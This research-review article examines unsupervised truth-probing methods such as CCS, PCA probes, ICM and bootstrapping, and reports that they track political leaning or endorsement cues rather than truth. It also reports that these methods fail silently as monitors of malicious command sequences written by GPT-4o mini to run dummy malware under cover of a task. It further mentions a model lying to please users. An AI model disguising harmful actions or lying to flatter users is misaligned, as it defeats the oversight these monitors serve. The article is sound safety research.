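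In the first test, the prompt told the base model that a professor had given a certain answer. That answer was chosen at random, so it was right half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the language model represents someone's endorsement more strongly than it does punctuation or tense.

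If a method that is normally right 80% of the time copies the professor on only a third of the problems, its accuracy falls to 70%. Its labels would still look sensible, because most of them would be right.

The methods failed more completely on the political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods correctly followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, except ensembles of PCA probes, one of the attempted remedies. The results for the news comments were similar. Even when the prompt asked about sexual content, every method except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely as sexual content, or more closely.

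These tests are more realistic than adding the words "Banana" and "Shed" to film reviews, as Farquhar and colleagues did, because political statements really do lean left or right. The tests also bear on ICM's successes, since Alizadeh and colleagues note that ICM seems to work only when the intended concept is already salient to the base model. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a probe based on ICM's idea of mutual predictability did about as well as CCS. They explain that both reward a clear separation between two groups of examples. Political leaning can provide that separation as well as truth can, so ICM would probably have the same weakness.

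### Mostly true or mostly false

Normalization should make CCS and PCA fail if every training claim is true, and both did much worse when all the training solutions were right. But when all of them were wrong, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data. In theory, normalization should hurt them equally in both cases, and Canavan and colleagues do not explain why it didn't.

The computer commands are closer to real use. GPT-4o mini wrote sequences of ten commands, and in the malicious ones it tried to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do an assigned task. If 99% of the sequences were safe, a method that labeled everything safe would be 99% accurate but would miss every malicious one. The researchers therefore measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5.

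With 99% or 100% safe training data, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. That is impressive because the probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, while CCS trained on balanced data reached 0.75. Larger base models may represent truth in a way that transfers better between subjects, but one comparison is weak evidence for that.

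The label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues partly blame salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a method that sorted them by length would do little better than guessing. A weaker language model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score well by recognising that model's commands instead of the malware.

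### Questions without a true answer

The last dataset mixed solutions to maths problems with claims such as that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and political opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

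where Var(G) is the variance of the maths scores, Var(P) that of the political scores, and μ_G and μ_P are the two averages. Three invented cases show how it works:

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half +1, half −1 | All +2 | 33% |

All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics, as in the bottom row. Bootstrapping treated political opinions like facts, as in the middle row, and marked all the liberal answers correct.

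These methods can give a confident answer to a question that has none, because they offer only two labels and most of them reward confidence. The confidence loss in CCS, for example, penalizes an undecided probe whether or not the question has an answer.

Bootstrapping can also turn a slight preference into a firm one. Suppose the base model gives liberal claims a 60% probability of being true and conservative claims 40%. The first round labels the liberal claims "True" and the conservative claims "False" and discards the percentages. The prompt for the next round then contains a perfect pattern, which the base model continues with much more confidence.

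Labels that follow political leaning would also score high on mutual predictability, because they are easy to predict from one another. ICM would therefore select the partisan labeling, and the rule that two opposite opinions cannot both be true would not prevent this.

Even probes trained on correct labels can be confident when they should not be. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 language models on true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They added a rule that let probes built to distinguish only true from false answer "neither" when uncertain, but the probes still often labeled the invented statements true or false with confidence.

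A probe with three classes did better, but it needs labeled examples of statements that are neither true nor false. Those examples were all about things that do not exist, so the probe might not classify a political opinion the same way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" in the activations are not exact opposites. This is a problem for CCS, which looks for a single direction for both.

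### Two remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the methods. One was to add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading components from PCA, in the hope that at least one would track truth. In the version without labels, they went through the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the running total on at least half the examples.

If most probes follow political leaning, their weighted sum will too. A weighted sum of linear probes is also a linear probe, so combining them only changes how the weights are chosen and cannot detect anything that a single probe could not. Still, on the political statements, ensembles of PCA probes were the only method that followed accuracy more than political leaning. They did not give a similar improvement on the news comments.

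The other remedy was to add easy labeled examples. Canavan and colleagues trained some probes to do well on both the CCS loss for the hard questions and the labeled number comparisons. They also used the easy examples to weight the probes in an ensemble, giving a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on them e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of one with 0.5. But if one probe out of 128 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the good one still gets only about 30% of the total weight.

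Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Earlier fixes were no more successful. Cluster normalization, which had reduced the effect of distracting words in other experiments, made little difference when a professor endorsed one of the solutions. The research group EleutherAI worked on a more robust successor to CCS in 2023 and described its experiments as largely unsuccessful.

Labels on easy questions rule out only the features that disagree with truth on those questions, just as observing green emeralds doesn't rule out that emeralds are grue. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts work well on other simple facts but poorly on harder tasks, however the prompt is worded.

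*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar gap for a language model that lies to please the user. Probes trained on one kind of truth usually worked on the others but missed these lies. Probes trained on every kind at once worked well on all of them. So some direction in the activations tracked truth across every kind, but labels from one kind were not enough to find it.

This makes varied labels more promising than label-free methods. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also supports this view, since it compares eight earlier probes and treats the make-up of their training data as the main difference between them. But people can supply labels only for questions they can answer, and label-free methods were meant to go beyond those questions.

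### Why nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers. Someone who uses a label-free method because they don't have the correct answers sees only the labels it produces and its own score, and both can look excellent when the method has gone wrong. Labels that follow political leaning, for example, are consistent, confident and easy to predict from one another, and the score measures those properties.

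Testing the method on a standard benchmark first would not help much, since the benchmark may lack the feature that causes trouble. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method did not work, people might not find out until it failed catastrophically.

People could still look for some warning signs without an answer key. If a method gives nearly the same labels for whether statements are accurate as for whether they are left-wing, something is wrong. But someone has to suspect political leaning to run this check, and a method that passes it might still be following something nobody had thought of.

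The experiments did not include ICM or any method that fine-tunes the language model, and mixing school maths with politics is artificial. The results show that the methods can fail on plausible data, but not how often they would fail in practice.

### Whether training favours truth

All these methods rely on the base model having picked up truth during training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours truth when the data contain equal amounts of truth and error. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In the other, all the errors for a given type of problem came from a single false rule. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

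It is tempting to measure the preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, but that exaggerates it. Suppose a language model has no preference and merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If it has not memorised which error it saw, and 12 are possible, it gives each about 0.04. The correct answer then beats any single error easily. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every error that could have occurred:

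share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A language model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Random errors, compared with the one in the data | Random errors, compared with all possible ones | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
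| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

A language model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the probability against random errors, and 59.4% on a second set of maths problems. The low figures for smaller models are partly an artefact, because those models put some probability on errors that never occurred. Against one false rule, the correct answer never got more than about half. Its share was slightly below half because the false answers tended to be shorter, and shorter texts have higher probabilities. Among answers of equal length, the largest model gave the correct answer 49.3%.

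The one exception was a false rule that added the same number to the result of the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. With that rule, the correct answer got 55.6% at the largest size and 62.6% at the smallest. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which consistent errors a language model will learn as readily as the truth.

Krestnikov has withdrawn the stronger claims in an earlier version of the paper. One was that language models resist a false system more strongly when its description is longer. The main evidence was that with two false rules instead of one, the smallest language model preferred the correct answer in 79% of comparisons, up from 47%. But the correct answer's share of the probability stayed at about 48%, and the language model had only divided the rest between two wrong answers. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference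 for truth appears at every size and that language models slightly favour false rules because they are simple.

Later runs with up to 3.08 billion parameters suggest that predictability matters more than complexity. When the choice of error depended on a single digit in the problem, a pattern a language model can learn, the correct answer's share fell to 43–45%, compared with 54–57% when the errors were random. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular error in the data, so this does not show that the models learned to predict the false answers over the correct ones. Their arithmetic predictions may only have become less certain.

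### What this means for coherence

Qiu and colleagues found that honest solutions to maths problems supported one another more than deceptive ones did. Krestnikov's results suggest that this may depend on the deceptive solutions being wrong in different ways. If they had all followed the same false rule, they might have supported one another just as well, and a method like Wen and colleagues' would have had no basis for picking the honest ones.

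The problem is worse when the error is more common than the truth, as some popular misconceptions may be. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest language model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%. The comparison is fair because the false rule, unlike random errors, gives only one wrong answer per problem.

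Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial language models, which are trained on far more than a few thousand maths problems. Much of that training text connects one subject with another, which could expose a false rule. For example, someone who believes that a(b + c) = ab + c can put in numbers and find that 2(3 + 4) is 14, not 10.

Krestnikov tried something like this by adding steps that checked the results against other parts of mathematics. The smallest language model then preferred the correct answer in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2% without the checks. For the model with 86 million parameters, the figures were 60.5% and 51.4%. This is weaker evidence than the 59%, because Krestnikov did not calculate the share against all possible errors.

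If the effect is real, coherence should work best where a false belief has many consequences that conflict with other training data. Hall's law of gravity, for example, fitted Mercury's orbit but failed when astronomers applied it to the Moon. A misconception with few consequences for other beliefs would not produce such conflicts, so it could be as coherent as the truth to a base model.
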